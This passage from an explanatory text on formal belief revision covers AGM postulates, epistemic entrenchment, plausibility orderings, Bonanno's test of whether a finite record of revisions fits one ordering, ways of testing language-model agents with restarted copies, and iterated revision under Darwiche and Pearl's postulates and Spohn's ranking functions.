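So the revisions by pairs determine the whole ranking. With five basic sentences there are 496 pairs of worlds, and if an agent satisfies the postulates, those 496 revisions determine how it would respond to all of the billions of possible inputs. A tester will usually have fewer revisions than that, and the next section deals with incomplete records. The ranking also shows only the order of the worlds, so Agent R's revisions from K are the same whether it considers w3 slightly less plausible than w2 or almost impossible.

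### The same ranking stated over sentences

Peter Gärdenfors described belief change with an ordering of sentences, which he called epistemic entrenchment. A belief is more entrenched than another if the agent would keep it when forced to give up one of the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent should first give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, so it should generally give up beliefs about single facts before beliefs about laws of nature.

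Entrenchment has five postulates of its own. The ordering must be transitive. A sentence must be at least as entrenched as anything that implies it, and a conjunction must be at least as entrenched as one of its two parts. Sentences the agent does not believe come at the bottom, and only logical truths can come at the top. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that orderings of this kind produce exactly the revisions that the eight postulates allow.

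Peppas and Williams translate between the entrenchment of sentences and the plausibility of worlds. For sentences that are neither logical truths nor contradictions, A is at most as entrenched as B exactly when some world where A is false is at least as plausible as every world where B is false. A belief's entrenchment therefore depends on the most plausible worlds where it is false, and the more plausible those worlds are, the less entrenched the belief is. After learning A, the agent believes B if "¬A or B" is more entrenched than ¬A.

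For Agent R, the most plausible world where q is false is w2, which ranks second. The only world where "p or q" is false is w4, which ranks last. So "p or q" is more entrenched than q, and Agent R keeps p when it learns ¬q. For Agent C, the most plausible world where q is false is w4, the only world where "p or q" is false. So q and "p or q" are equally entrenched, and Agent C gives up p. Its most entrenched belief about the backup is "if the server is running, the backup succeeded", which is false only in w2. Agent C keeps this conditional when it learns ¬q, and infers that the server is stopped.

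### What a pass leaves unknown

In *Belief Revision*, Friedman and Halpern say that an agent that satisfies the postulates acts as though it has an ordering. An artificial agent need not store this ordering anywhere, because the theorem concerns only which beliefs result from which inputs. With 30 basic sentences there are more than a billion worlds. Few systems would keep an explicit list that long, but a system could work out each comparison when it needed one.

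Passing the tests also does not show that an ordering caused the behaviour. Suppose somebody ranks the four worlds on paper, uses the ranking to work out the response to every possible input, and writes the responses into a lookup table. A program that only consults the table will pass without using the ranking. The ranking would still describe the program's behaviour correctly and compactly, and the tester could use it to predict responses not yet observed.

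The ordering may also have no basis in evidence. A program could write each world as a string of ones and zeros, put the worlds that fit K first, and rank the rest in numerical order. The program would satisfy every postulate, but which beliefs it gave up would depend on the order in which the programmer listed the basic sentences.

A pass also applies to only one belief set. As Friedman and Halpern point out, a revision operation corresponds to a family of rankings, one for each belief set, and nothing in AGM connects them. So Agent R could adopt Agent C's view of crashes as soon as it accepts its first piece of news. Work on repeated revision addresses how the ranking itself should change.

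### Languages without "or"

The proof of transitivity used the set S, so it assumed that the agent could learn "the actual world is u, v or x" and nothing more. Some formal languages contain no such sentence, including Horn logic, which many rule-based programs use. Its sentences are rules of the form "if a and b, then c", plain facts, and statements that certain facts cannot all hold together. It cannot in general express "a or b".

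Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran, in *General Belief Revision*, describe an agent in this language that satisfies all eight postulates but fits no ordering. There are three basic sentences, p, q and r, and the agent initially believes that all three are false. On learning p, it concludes that q is true and r is false. On learning r, it concludes that p is true and q is false. On learning q, it concludes that r is true and p is false. It therefore prefers the world where only p and q are true to the one where only p and r are true, that one to the world where only q and r are true, and that one to the first, which is a cycle that no ordering allows.

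In classical logic, a tester could expose the circle by telling the agent that exactly two of p, q and r are true. No Horn sentence has that meaning. If a Horn sentence is true in two worlds, it is also true in the world where only the facts common to both hold. Any Horn sentence true in all three worlds of the circle is therefore also true in the world where p, q and r are all false. The agent already believes it is in that world, so it keeps that belief when told such a sentence, and the conflict never arises.

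To exclude such cases, Delgrande and colleagues add a ninth postulate, called Acyc. It applies to any chain of inputs in which each is compatible with what the agent would believe on learning the next, and the last is compatible with what it would believe on learning the first. In such a chain, the first input must also be compatible with what the agent would believe on learning the last. They also require that the language can describe the most plausible worlds for any input. With these two additions, the theorem holds again for any logic with finitely many worlds. The additions change nothing in classical propositional logic, because Acyc follows from the original eight postulates and the language can describe every set of worlds.

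Horn logic also differs in that two different orderings can produce exactly the same revisions. If no input limits the agent's choice to only two particular worlds, its revisions may not show whether it considers them tied, so even a complete record of those revisions may fail to identify one ordering.

Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically*, cover a much wider range of logics. They keep the original postulates and replace transitivity with a weaker condition on the ranking. They also prove that in every logic where sentences can be joined by "or", an agent that satisfies the postulates always fits some transitive ordering. A tester who questions an agent in English can therefore rely on the usual theorem, as long as some of the questions use "or". For a memory that stores only facts and simple rules, the tester should check directly for circles in the ranking.

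An infinite language causes a different difficulty, because there may be no most plausible world to choose. In one example from Falakh and colleagues, the agent ranks worlds outside K by how many basic sentences are true in them. A higher number makes a world more plausible as long as it is finite, and worlds with infinitely many are the least plausible. For every world outside K, then, another world outside K is more plausible. If the input contradicts K, the agent has no most plausible world to select and ends up with a contradiction. Grove's requirement of a smallest sphere rules this out. The problem doesn't arise in a test with a small, fixed vocabulary.

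### Agents with several conflicting preferences

The theorem requires every pair of worlds to be comparable. In *Rational Belief Revision*, Doyle (1991) argued that real agents rarely have enough information for this. An agent may prefer one belief to another because it is more specific, more recent, more probable, or comes from a better authority. Each criterion leaves many comparisons undecided, since an authority may have no opinion on a subject and the agent may not know the probabilities. The criteria can also conflict. Someone who believes that Quakers are pacifists and that Republicans are not has no obvious way to decide whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist.

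The agent would have to combine its criteria into one ranking, and here Doyle drew on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting. With Michael Wellman, he had proved that if there are more than two alternatives, no method of combining partial rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any set of rankings, and always produces a transitive one.
- If some criterion strictly prefers X to Y and none strictly prefers Y to X, the combined ranking puts X ahead.
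- How it ranks X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion decides every comparison regardless of the others.
- If any criterion can compare X and Y, so can the combined ranking.

Majority voting shows how the trouble starts. Suppose that an agent has three criteria for ranking the worlds left open by "not both":

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
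| Recency | w2 | w4 | w3 |
| Authority | w4 | w3 | w2 |
| Probability | w3 | w2 | w4 |

Two of the three criteria favour w2 over w4, two favour w4 over w3, and two favour w3 over w2. An agent that decided each pair by majority would have the circular preferences described earlier, even though each criterion alone orders the worlds without a cycle.

Doyle's result concerns methods that must work whatever preferences the criteria give, so it does not imply that every agent with several criteria will fail. A particular agent's criteria may rarely conflict. Doyle suggested limiting the kinds of preference that the method has to handle. An agent can also put its criteria in order of importance and use the second only when the first gives no answer. If every criterion ranks all the worlds, this always yields a transitive ranking, so the agent passes, but the first criterion then decides every comparison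 between worlds it does not rank equally. Doyle considered such schemes inflexible and expected them to need continual adjustment by hand.

Doyle also objected to how AGM handles ties. When two worlds tie for most plausible, an AGM agent suspends judgement between them. Doyle saw no reason why an agent indifferent between two positions should not simply adopt one. Lindström and Rabinowicz generalized Grove's theory along these lines, so that a single input can have several equally reasonable revisions. If such an agent picks at random between tied positions, a tester who expects a single answer will record an inconsistency.

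### Rankings with vague positions

If an agent fails some of the postulates, a looser kind of ranking may still describe it. In *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, Booth and Varzinczak (2026) give each world a range of positions instead of a single one. One world is strictly more plausible than another only if its whole range comes before the other's. If the ranges overlap, the agent has no preference between the two worlds. This indifference is not transitive, because a wide range can overlap two narrow ones that do not overlap each other.

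In their example, which also uses p and q, lower numbers mean greater plausibility. World w1 ranges from 0 to 1, w3 is at 1, w4 ranges from 0 to 3, and w2 from 2 to 3. Since w1 and w3 are both strictly more plausible than w2, the agent rules out w2 and so believes that if the server is running, the backup succeeded. It then learns that the backup failed, which leaves only w2 and w4. Their ranges overlap, so the agent considers both possible and has no belief about whether the server is running. But the new information was compatible with its earlier beliefs, so Vacuity required it to keep the conditional and conclude that the server is stopped.

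Agents of this kind can break Vacuity and Subexpansion, but they satisfy the other six postulates and one further condition:

K\*(A ∨ B) ⊆ K\*A ∪ K\*B

Anything the agent would believe on learning "A or B", it would also believe on learning A alone or on learning B alone. Booth and Varzinczak prove that these properties together characterize the agents whose revisions fit some ranking by ranges. Vacuity returns if the worlds that fit K are all strictly ahead of the rest. For an agent that believes p and q, this raises the number of acceptable combinations of responses from 13 to 19, still out of 189. A tester who finds violations of Subexpansion should therefore check this condition before concluding that the agent has no stable ranking, since the only problem may be that its comparisons are imprecise.

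They also consider ranges whose end comes before their beginning, to represent worlds that make no sense to the agent. For example, if someone's five-year-old nephew claims to have had lunch with King Charles, the claim may be true only in worlds that make no sense to them. An agent that accepts such a claim has no coherent world left to believe in, so it satisfies Success but violates Consistency. If it refuses the claim, it keeps Consistency but gives up Success, which makes it a credibility-limited agent, as described in the last section. It may accept the same claim later, for example after hearing that the King visited a local school that day.

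## Testing a finite record of revisions against a single ordering

Grove's theorem assumes that we know how the agent would respond to every possible input, but a tester sees only some of the responses. With three basic sentences, there are 255 consistent inputs that differ in meaning, and a tester might try twenty of them. Those twenty responses may break no postulate, yet it may be impossible to answer the other 235 inputs without breaking one.

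In *Rational choice and AGM belief revision*, the economist Giacomo Bonanno (2009) distinguishes a full revision function, which gives a response to every input, from a partial one, which covers only some. He shows that, if the number of worlds is finite, a partial function can be extended to a full one that satisfies all eight postulates exactly when at least one plausibility ordering reproduces every response in the partial function. A record with such an ordering is called rationalizable.

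If an ordering reproduces the record, it can also supply the missing responses, and by Grove's theorem the resulting full function satisfies the postulates. Conversely, if some full function satisfies the postulates and agrees with the record, the theorem provides an ordering that generates this function and therefore reproduces the record.

If a record fails the test, the agent must violate at least one postulate, no matter how it would have answered the questions it wasn't asked. A pass shows only that some set of answers to those questions would satisfy the postulates, and the agent's own answers might be different.

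### Revisions as choices

Bonanno's result is based on revealed preference theory, in which economists infer what people prefer from what they choose. A shopper who takes an apple when pears are also on offer apparently likes apples at least as much as pears. Economists then check whether any single ranking of the goods accounts for all the shopper's choices. Rott (1993), in *Belief contraction in the context of the general theory of rational choice*, had already used revealed preference to give new proofs of the main AGM theorems about partial meet contraction, and Bonanno applied the connection to records with gaps.

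The basic structure is a choice frame, which has three parts:

- Ω, a set of states, here the possible worlds.
- ℰ, a collection of sets of worlds. Each set E in ℰ is an input the agent might receive, and consists of the worlds where that input is true. ℰ always includes Ω itself and never the empty set.
- f, a function that assigns to each E in ℰ a non-empty subset f(E) of E.

For a shopper, E would be a menu and f(E) the items chosen from it. For an agent that revises its beliefs, f(E) contains the worlds it considers possible after learning E. Since Ω rules nothing out, f(Ω) contains the worlds that fit the agent's original beliefs.

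Economists often require the collection of menus to have some structure, for example that any two menus can be combined into a third. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part II* (Bonanno, 2011) drops this requirement and lets ℰ be any collection, typically a small one. A tester's list of questions is also usually small and lacks this structure.

A choice frame assumes Closure, Success, Consistency and Extensionality, because it records each input as a set of worlds and each response as a non-empty subset of that set. The tester must therefore check these four postulates before turning the agent's answers into a choice frame. For instance, if the agent gives different answers to two equivalent wordings, the tester has no single f(E) to record.

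### Finding a cycle

To decide whether a record is rationalizable, the tester can draw a diagram with one point for each world. For every input E, an arrow runs from each world w in f(E) to every other world w′ in E, meaning that w is at least as plausible as w′. If w′ is not in f(E), the arrow is strict, meaning that w is more plausible than w′, because the agent ruled out w′ when it could have kept it. The tester also treats the original beliefs as the response to the input Ω and draws arrows for them in the same way. The record is not rationalizable exactly when some cycle of arrows includes a strict one.

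Such a cycle rules out any ordering, because it would make a world more plausible than itself. If there is no such cycle, the tester can construct an ordering. The tester puts two worlds in the same group if each can be reached from the other along the arrows, and treats the members of a group as tied. The arrows between groups never form a cycle, so the tester can rank the groups with every arrow between them pointing downwards. Each world in f(E) then ranks at least as high as everything else in E. A world in E that the agent ruled out has a strict arrow pointing to it from a world in f(E). These two worlds can't be in the same group, because that would complete a forbidden cycle, so the ruled-out world ranks lower. The ordering therefore selects f(E) from E.

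Suppose the agent believes p, "the server is running", and q, "the backup succeeded". The tester sends one message to each of three copies of the agent.

| The copy learns | Worlds allowed | World left open | Strict arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly one of p and q is true | w2, w3 | w2: it keeps p | w2 → w3 |
| the server is stopped (¬p) | w3, w4 | w3: it keeps q | w3 → w4 |
| the backup failed (¬q) | w2, w4 | w4: it drops p as well | w4 → w2 |

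Each answer is defensible, since backups fail more often than servers, a backup may finish before the server stops, and a failed backup may be a sign of a crash. The answers break no postulate on these inputs. All three inputs contradict K, so Inclusion and Vacuity impose no constraint, and no input implies another, so Superexpansion and Subexpansion impose none either. Yet the arrows form a cycle, the reverse of the one in the last section, so the record fails. This result doesn't depend on any special feature of AGM, because no assignment of probabilities to w2, w3 and w4 would make the chosen world the more likely of the two in all three cases.

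The agent's revisions would still not fit a single ordering if it had formed no view about the server on learning that the backup failed. There would then be arrows in both directions between w2 and w4, and the cycle would still contain two strict arrows. Bonanno (2011), in *Belief Change in Branching Time*, gives an example of this kind, with two strict preferences and a tie.

The same diagram also shows violations of Inclusion and Vacuity. Suppose an agent believes only p, so that w1 and w2 are open, and gives up p on learning that the backup failed. Its original beliefs produce a strict arrow from w2 to w4. Its new beliefs leave w2 and w4 open and produce an arrow from w4 to w2, which completes a cycle.

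Bonanno states the criterion in terms of inputs instead of worlds, building on a condition that Bengt Hansson published in 1968 for choices in general. If some of the inputs can be arranged in a circle so that each response leaves open at least one world that the previous input allowed, then any two neighbouring inputs E and F must satisfy E ∩ f(F) = f(E) ∩ F. In the example, E can be "exactly one" and F can be "the server is stopped". The response to F leaves open w3, which E allows, but the response to E leaves open nothing that F allows, so the equation fails. This criterion always agrees with the one that uses arrows, which is probably easier to program.

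The tester needs to know exactly which worlds the agent leaves open. Suppose the agent learns that p and q are not both true, and the tester asks only whether the server is running. If the agent says it isn't, the agent may have left open w3, w4 or both. The record then fails the test only if all three ways of completing it fail.

### Arrow's Axiom and the question that exposes a cycle

Economists have a simpler condition for comparing two choices, named after Kenneth Arrow. It applies when one input implies another:

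If E ⊆ F and E ∩ f(F) ≠ ∅, then f(E) = E ∩ f(F).

Superexpansion and Subexpansion together constrain how an agent responds to two recorded inputs, F and a more specific E. If the agent still considers some E-worlds possible after learning F, then learning E instead should leave exactly those worlds open. The onlooker in Rott's hiring example violates this requirement by favouring Becker when there are three candidates but Andrews when Cortez is no longer one of them.

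Every rationalizable record satisfies Arrow's Axiom, but the converse is false (Bonanno 2015, a game theory textbook). The three answers above are a counterexample. The only recorded input that contains any of the others is Ω, and the agent's response to it, w1, lies in none of them, so the axiom never applies.

It does apply once the tester asks about "p and q are not both true", which is true in w2, w3 and w4. The agent has seven possible responses. The table's second column gives one of the earlier inputs. The third gives the worlds that remain if the agent simply adds that input to its new beliefs, and the fourth gives the world it left open when it learned that input directly.

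| Left open after "not both" | Earlier input | Left after adding it | Left after learning it directly | Postulates broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w2 | the backup failed | w2 | w4 | both |
| w3 | exactly one | w3 | w2 | both |
| w4 | the server is stopped | w4 | w3 | both |
| w2, w3 | the backup failed | w2 | w4 | both |
| w3, w4 | exactly one | w3 | w2 | both |
| w2, w4 | the server is stopped | w4 | w3 | both |
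| w2, w3, w4 | the backup failed | w2, w4 | w4 | Superexpansion |

Every response breaks Superexpansion, and all but the last also break Subexpansion.

The method works for any cycle with a strict arrow. The tester joins the inputs that produced the arrows with "or" to form a new input, F. On learning F, the agent must leave open at least one world, and that world belongs to one of the original inputs, E. By Arrow's Axiom, the agent must then also leave open everything in f(E), including the world where E's arrow starts. The previous arrow in the cycle points to that world, so the previous arrow's input contains it too, and the same reasoning applies to that input. Continuing round the cycle, the agent must leave open every world on it. By Arrow's Axiom again, the agent must then have left open the world each arrow points to when it learned that arrow's input, so no arrow can be strict. But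 at least one arrow is strict, so the agent must violate the axiom whatever it says about F. A tester who finds such a cycle can therefore turn it into an explicit violation with one more question.

Bonanno defends failing an agent over a question nobody has asked, arguing that an agent able to examine its own dispositions could ask itself the question and would discover that its planned responses to the actual inputs are inconsistent with each other.

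Checking Arrow's Axiom is enough for some records. Bonanno is mainly interested in players of a game who remember everything they knew and did earlier. When such a player learns that it is their turn, any two messages they might receive are either incompatible or nested, meaning that one implies the other. In a record of such messages, any cycle with a strict arrow includes a violation of the axiom. The same is true of records made by a tester who begins with one message and only adds detail to it. This tester can skip the search for cycles, but will never find the kind of inconsistency in the three-answer example.

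### Predicting answers from a short record

A record that passes may fit several orderings. Suppose the agent keeps p on learning that the backup failed, and keeps q on learning that the server is stopped. Then w2 and w3 are both more plausible than w4, but the record doesn't determine how they compare with each other. Three orderings fit, each giving a different answer to "exactly one is true". The tester can learn more about the agent by asking that question, but the answer can't reveal an inconsistency, because any answer is consistent with the record.

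Now suppose that the agent again keeps p on learning that the backup failed, but forms no view about the backup on learning that the server is stopped. Then w2 is more plausible than w3 and w4, which are tied, and only one ordering fits. The tester can now predict the answer to every further question, so each one is a test. For example, the agent should keep p on learning that exactly one of the two sentences is true. A good test probably begins with questions to which the fitting orderings give different answers, to narrow them down, and then moves to questions to which they give the same answer, to check the prediction.

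### How often random answers pass

Once an agent has settled on w1, the other three worlds form three pairs. For each pair, the agent can select either world or leave both open, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible records. Thirteen of them pass, one for each possible ranking, so an agent that picks its answers at random passes almost half the time.

| Worlds compared | Pairs | Possible records | Records that pass | Chance that random answers pass |
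|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 13 | 48% |
| 4 | 6 | 729 | 75 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 59,049 | 541 | 0.9% |
| 7 | 21 | about 10.5 billion | 47,293 | 1 in 220,000 |

The last row covers three basic sentences, where one world fits the agent's beliefs and seven do not. Twenty-one questions are then enough to make passing by chance very unlikely.

The choice of questions matters as well as their number. With three worlds, a tester who asks about only two of the pairs learns nothing about consistency, because all nine possible records pass. With four worlds arranged in a square, a tester who asks about the four sides but not the two diagonals will find that 51 of the 81 possible records pass, or 63%, compared with 10% when the test covers all six pairs. Questions about larger sets can help even more. Adding "not both" to the three-pair test gives the 189 combinations counted in the last section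 and cuts the chance of passing by luck from 48% to 7%.

Forcing the agent to choose makes the test easier to pass. If the tester doesn't accept "I don't know", each pair has only two possible answers, and six of the eight possible records pass with three worlds (75%), or 24 of 64 with four (38%). But if the agent is allowed to suspend judgement, it can always pass by doing so every time. The tester should therefore report how often the agent took a definite view, as well as whether it passed.

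### Restarting the agent

All these calculations assume that one ordering lies behind every answer, which may be false if the agent receives the inputs one after another. Bonanno (2009), in *Revealed preference, iterated belief revision and dynamic games*, allows an input to change the agent's disposition to revise its beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. In one example, the agent satisfies the postulates at every moment but has to reverse the order of two worlds after one piece of news. If a tester pooled the agent's answers from before and after the news, they would form a cycle, even though the agent was consistent at each moment.

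Bonanno represents the alternatives with branching time, in which one moment can have several possible next moments, each with its own input. A person follows only one branch, so the tester has to ask what they would have believed on the others. With a language model, the tester can save the conversation before the new information arrives, give each input to a separate copy, and observe the response on every branch. Every copy starts with the same text and the same model, which is a considerable advantage over experiments on people, whose answer to the second question may depend on the first.

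The tester should also use a fresh copy for each follow-up question. To find out which worlds the agent leaves open after "not both", the tester has to ask one question about the server and another about the backup. In the theory, asking a question does not change the agent's beliefs, but in a conversation the model reads its first answer before answering the second question.

Even without restarting the agent, a tester can use some sequences of inputs. Suppose the agent learns E and then a more specific F, and F is compatible with what it believed after learning E. If the agent satisfies the postulates before and after learning E, it ends up with the same beliefs as if it had learned F directly. When F contradicts those intermediate beliefs, the tester needs an extra assumption. Bonanno assumes that the result is still the same, and notes that the best-known theories of repeated revision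 imply this. For other sequences, the tester needs a model of how the agent's state changes. Booth and Nittka, in *Reconstructing an Agent's Epistemic State from Observations about its Beliefs and Non-beliefs*, construct such a model from an agent's responses to a series of inputs and use it to infer what the agent believed at other times.

### Answers that vary from run to run

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two copies restarted from the same state may give different answers. The cycle test does not account for this. Suppose an agent has a strict ranking of the worlds, but each answer about a pair has an independent 10% chance of being reversed. If the tester asks about every pair once, the record contains a cycle 9% of the time with three worlds, 25% with four and 78% with seven. Tests with enough worlds to detect agents that answer at random therefore also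 fail most agents that have a strict ranking but occasionally reverse an answer.

An obvious remedy is to ask each question many times and use the most common answer. This works if the agent has one ranking and makes occasional errors. But the model might instead follow a different ranking on each run. Suppose that a third of the runs follow each of these rankings, from most to least plausible:

- w2, w3, w4
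- w3, w4, w2
- w4, w2, w3

The most common answers, each given by two thirds of the runs, then form a cycle even though every run follows a valid ordering. Majority voting caused the same problem for an agent with several criteria.

Economists face a similar difficulty when they have data on a population of shoppers. In what they call a random utility model, each choice follows a proper ranking, but the ranking varies from one shopper to another. A tester can apply the idea to runs of a language model. Let a be the share of runs that select w2 alone over w3, b the share that select w3 alone over w4, and c the share that select w4 alone over w2. No single ordering can satisfy more than two of these three preferences. If every run follows some ordering, and the mix of orderings is the same for all three questions, then:

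a + b + c ≤ 2

If the total is clearly above 2, no mixture of orderings can explain the answers. The limit of 2 also applies to the circle in the opposite direction.

With 100 runs of each question, shares of 90% give a total of 2.7 with a standard error of about 0.05, so the agent clearly fails. Shares of 70% give a total of 2.1 with a standard error of about 0.08, a result that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs of each question, the standard error falls to about 0.025, and a total of 2.1 would be good evidence of inconsistency.

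A total below 2 does not show that the agent has a single stable ordering, since the three rankings above give exactly 2. To test for stability, the tester also has to check how often separate runs agree. Repeating the test also does not correct for misinterpreted wording. If the model interprets "exactly one is true" in an unintended way, it may do so on all 1,000 runs, so the tester should spread the runs over several wordings of each message.

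## Repeated revision and whether the rules lead to true beliefs

Outside a test, an agent keeps running from one message to the next, so it may learn A and then B. AGM determines the result of the second revision only if B is compatible with K\*A, the agent's beliefs after learning A. In that case, (K\*A)\*B is the same as K\*(A ∧ B). If B contradicts K\*A, the agent needs a ranking to decide which beliefs to give up. AGM does not supply one, because revision uses a belief set and a ranking but returns only a belief set.

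*Belief Revision I* (Huber 2014) illustrates the gap with the example of Sophia, who expects rain on Tuesday and sunshine on Wednesday and thinks weather forecasts are never wrong. On Monday she learns that the forecast predicts rain on both days. She gives up her belief about Wednesday because she holds it least firmly. Then Tuesday turns out sunny. Either forecasts are unreliable or she misheard this one, but she has no updated version of the ranking she used on Monday with which to decide between these explanations.

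### Why revision has to act on epistemic states

Friedman and Halpern argue that revision should take an epistemic state and return another epistemic state. The AGM postulates carry over easily. For example, Success becomes A ∈ Bel(E\*A), where E is the original state, Bel(E) is its belief set, and E\*A is the state after learning A.

Under AGM, learning something the agent already believes leaves its belief set unchanged, a rule that Rott once described as beyond controversy. Friedman and Halpern point out that the news may still make the belief firmer, and so affect later revisions. Suppose an agent believes that the server is running and that the backup succeeded, and is surer about the backup. If it learns that the two are not both true, it gives up the belief that the server is running. But if somebody first confirms that the server is running, it may give up the belief about the backup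 instead, even though its belief set was the same in both cases when it learned that the two were not both true.

### The Darwiche and Pearl postulates

The computer scientists Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl argued in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision* (1997) that AGM is too weak to prevent improper responses to a sequence of observations. They proposed four postulates for how the plausibility ordering may change. In the table, the agent learns B first and A second, and the last column gives the equivalent condition on how learning B may change the ordering.

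| | In symbols | Condition on the ordering when the agent learns B |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If A implies B, then Bel(E\*B\*A) = Bel(E\*A) | Worlds where B is true keep their order among themselves. |
| C2 | If A implies ¬B, then Bel(E\*B\*A) = Bel(E\*A) | Worlds where B is false keep their order among themselves. |
| C3 | If B ∈ Bel(E\*A), then B ∈ Bel(E\*B\*A) | If a B-world was more plausible than a ¬B-world, it remains so. |
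| C4 | If ¬B ∉ Bel(E\*A), then ¬B ∉ Bel(E\*B\*A) | If a B-world was at least as plausible as a ¬B-world, it remains so. |

C1 applies when the second message is more specific than the first, and C2 applies when the second message contradicts the first. In both cases, the first message should not affect what the agent ends up believing. C3 and C4 prevent evidence for B from later counting against B. Darwiche and Pearl showed that none of the four conditions follows from the others by giving, for each one, a revision method that violates it but satisfies AGM and the other three.

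A tester can check all four with saved copies of the agent. To test C2, the tester tells one copy that the backup succeeded and then that it failed, and tells another only that it failed. The two copies should then agree about the server.

Freund and Lehmann proved that C2 contradicts AGM if revision acts on belief sets. Their proof uses a contradiction as one of the inputs, but the conflict also arises with consistent inputs. Suppose one agent believes only that the server is running (w1 and w2 are open), and another believes only that the server is running if and only if the backup succeeded (w1 and w4 are open). Both learn that the backup succeeded, so both now believe only that the server is running and the backup succeeded. Then both learn that the backup failed. C2 requires each to respond as though it had heard only the second message, so the first agent should conclude that the server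 is running and the second that it is stopped. But if revision depended only on the belief set and the input, the two agents would have to respond identically.

The contradiction disappears once the postulates apply to epistemic states, because the two agents can share a belief set and still rank w2 and w4 differently. Darwiche and Pearl adopted this reading in the 1997 version of their paper. Freund and Lehmann kept belief sets and proposed a different postulate, under which an agent's new beliefs depend only on the input whenever the input contradicts its old ones. They admit that starting from scratch after every such contradiction does not look like what one wanted.

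### Natural and lexicographic revision

Two well-known methods satisfy AGM and all four of the new postulates. Natural revision, which Craig Boutilier proposed, moves the most plausible worlds where the input is true to first place and leaves the rest of the order unchanged. Lexicographic revision moves all the worlds where the input is true ahead of all the worlds where it is false, and keeps the old order within each group. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) uses lexicographic revision to model the training of a simple kind of neural network.

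Agent R, from the section on plausibility orderings, ranks w1 first, w2 second, and w3 and w4 last. It learns that the backup failed, and then that the server is stopped. Semicolons separate the levels of the ranking.

| | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking at the start | w1; w2; w3 and w4 | w1; w2; w3 and w4 |
| Ranking after "the backup failed" | w2; w1; w3 and w4 | w2; w4; w1; w3 |
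| Beliefs | running, backup failed | running, backup failed |
| Ranking after "the server is stopped" | w3 and w4; w2; w1 | w4; w3; w2; w1 |
| Beliefs | stopped, no view of the backup | stopped, backup failed |

The two methods agree after the first message. After the second, the agent that uses natural revision no longer believes that the backup failed, although nothing it was told casts doubt on this. In Darwiche and Pearl's own example, which Friedman and Halpern repeat, an observer sees an animal that looks like a bird and, on closer inspection, is red. When an expert then says that it is a mammal, an observer who uses natural revision stops believing that it is red.

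Lexicographic revision avoids this, but it gives each new message priority over everything that came before. Suppose the second message had been "the server is running if and only if the backup succeeded", which leaves only w1 and w4. The lexicographic agent still believes that the backup failed and concludes that the server is down. The natural agent returns to its original view that the backup succeeded and the server is running. If the first message came from an unreliable monitoring script, the natural agent's response looks better.

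Since C1 to C4 permit both methods, a tester who checks only these postulates will miss the forgetting. Yi Jin and Michael Thielscher proposed a further condition to rule it out. Under it, an agent that treats a belief as independent of the input before the revision should still do so afterwards. Huber thinks the idea is right but the condition is too strong, because it counts too many sentences as independent.

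### Ranking functions

How far the agent should trust the first message is a matter of degree, which an ordering cannot represent. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn represented it with numbers. A ranking function κ gives each world a rank of 0, 1, 2 and so on, with higher ranks for worlds that would be more surprising if they were the actual one. At least one world has rank 0. The rank of a sentence, κ(A), is the lowest rank of any world where A is true. The agent believes A with firmness α if κ(¬A) = α and α is at least 1.

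When the agent learns A, it must also decide how firmly to believe it. If the firmness is α, the new ranks are:

- κ(w) − κ(A) for each world w where A is true
- κ(w) − κ(¬A) + α for each world w where A is false

The distances within each group stay the same, and α sets the distance between the groups. Let Agent R's ranks be 0 for w1, 1 for w2, and 3 for both w3 and w4.

| | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
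| At the start | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| After "the backup failed", with firmness 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| After "the backup failed", with firmness 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

If the agent then learns that the server is stopped, it still believes that the backup failed, with either firmness, because w4 ranks ahead of w3 in both rows. If it instead learns that "the server is running if and only if the backup succeeded", the result depends on the firmness. With firmness 1 it returns to w1 and rejects the report of a failed backup, while with firmness 3 it accepts w4 and concludes that the server is stopped.

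The size of the gaps therefore affects the second revision, although it makes no difference to a single revision. If w3 and w4 had started at rank 2, the ordering would have been the same, but the agent with firmness 1 would have left both w1 and w4 open. A tester can measure such gaps by using pairs of messages.

Darwiche and Pearl used ranking functions to show that their postulates can be satisfied together. Their agent always accepts new information with firmness 1, and changes nothing if it already believed the information. Friedman and Halpern object that this choice seems arbitrary. They think the dispute is over what counts as an observation. If the agent observes only what is certainly true, it never has to revise by A and then by ¬A, so C2 rarely applies. If an observation can be wrong, someone has to specify its strength relative to the agent's other beliefs. A tester who sends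 contradictory messages to a language model faces the same choice, and should tell the model how reliable each source is.

### Stalnaker's counterexamples

In 2009 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker published counterexamples to C1 and C2. His counterexample to C1 resembles an older puzzle about composers, which Strasser and Antonelli (2024) set out in *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony*. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. If they learn that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, they no longer know which country the two share, but they still think Satie is French. If they learn that all three are compatriots, they may reasonably think that all three are French or that all three are Italian.

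C1 forbids this combination. "All three are compatriots" implies "Verdi and Bizet are compatriots", so hearing the weaker message first should make no difference. But somebody who has heard it first still believes that Satie is French. The stronger message is compatible with that belief, so they must conclude that all three are French. Subexpansion alone forbids the same combination, even without repeated revision, so anyone who finds the example convincing disagrees with AGM itself.

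It is not decisive. "All French" makes only one of the original beliefs false, while "all Italian" makes two false, which is a reason to prefer the first. An agent without this preference treats "all French" as level with both "all Italian" and "Verdi and Bizet Italian, Satie French", even though it ranks the latter ahead of "all Italian". Its indifference is not transitive, and the rankings by ranges that Booth and Varzinczak studied describe it well.

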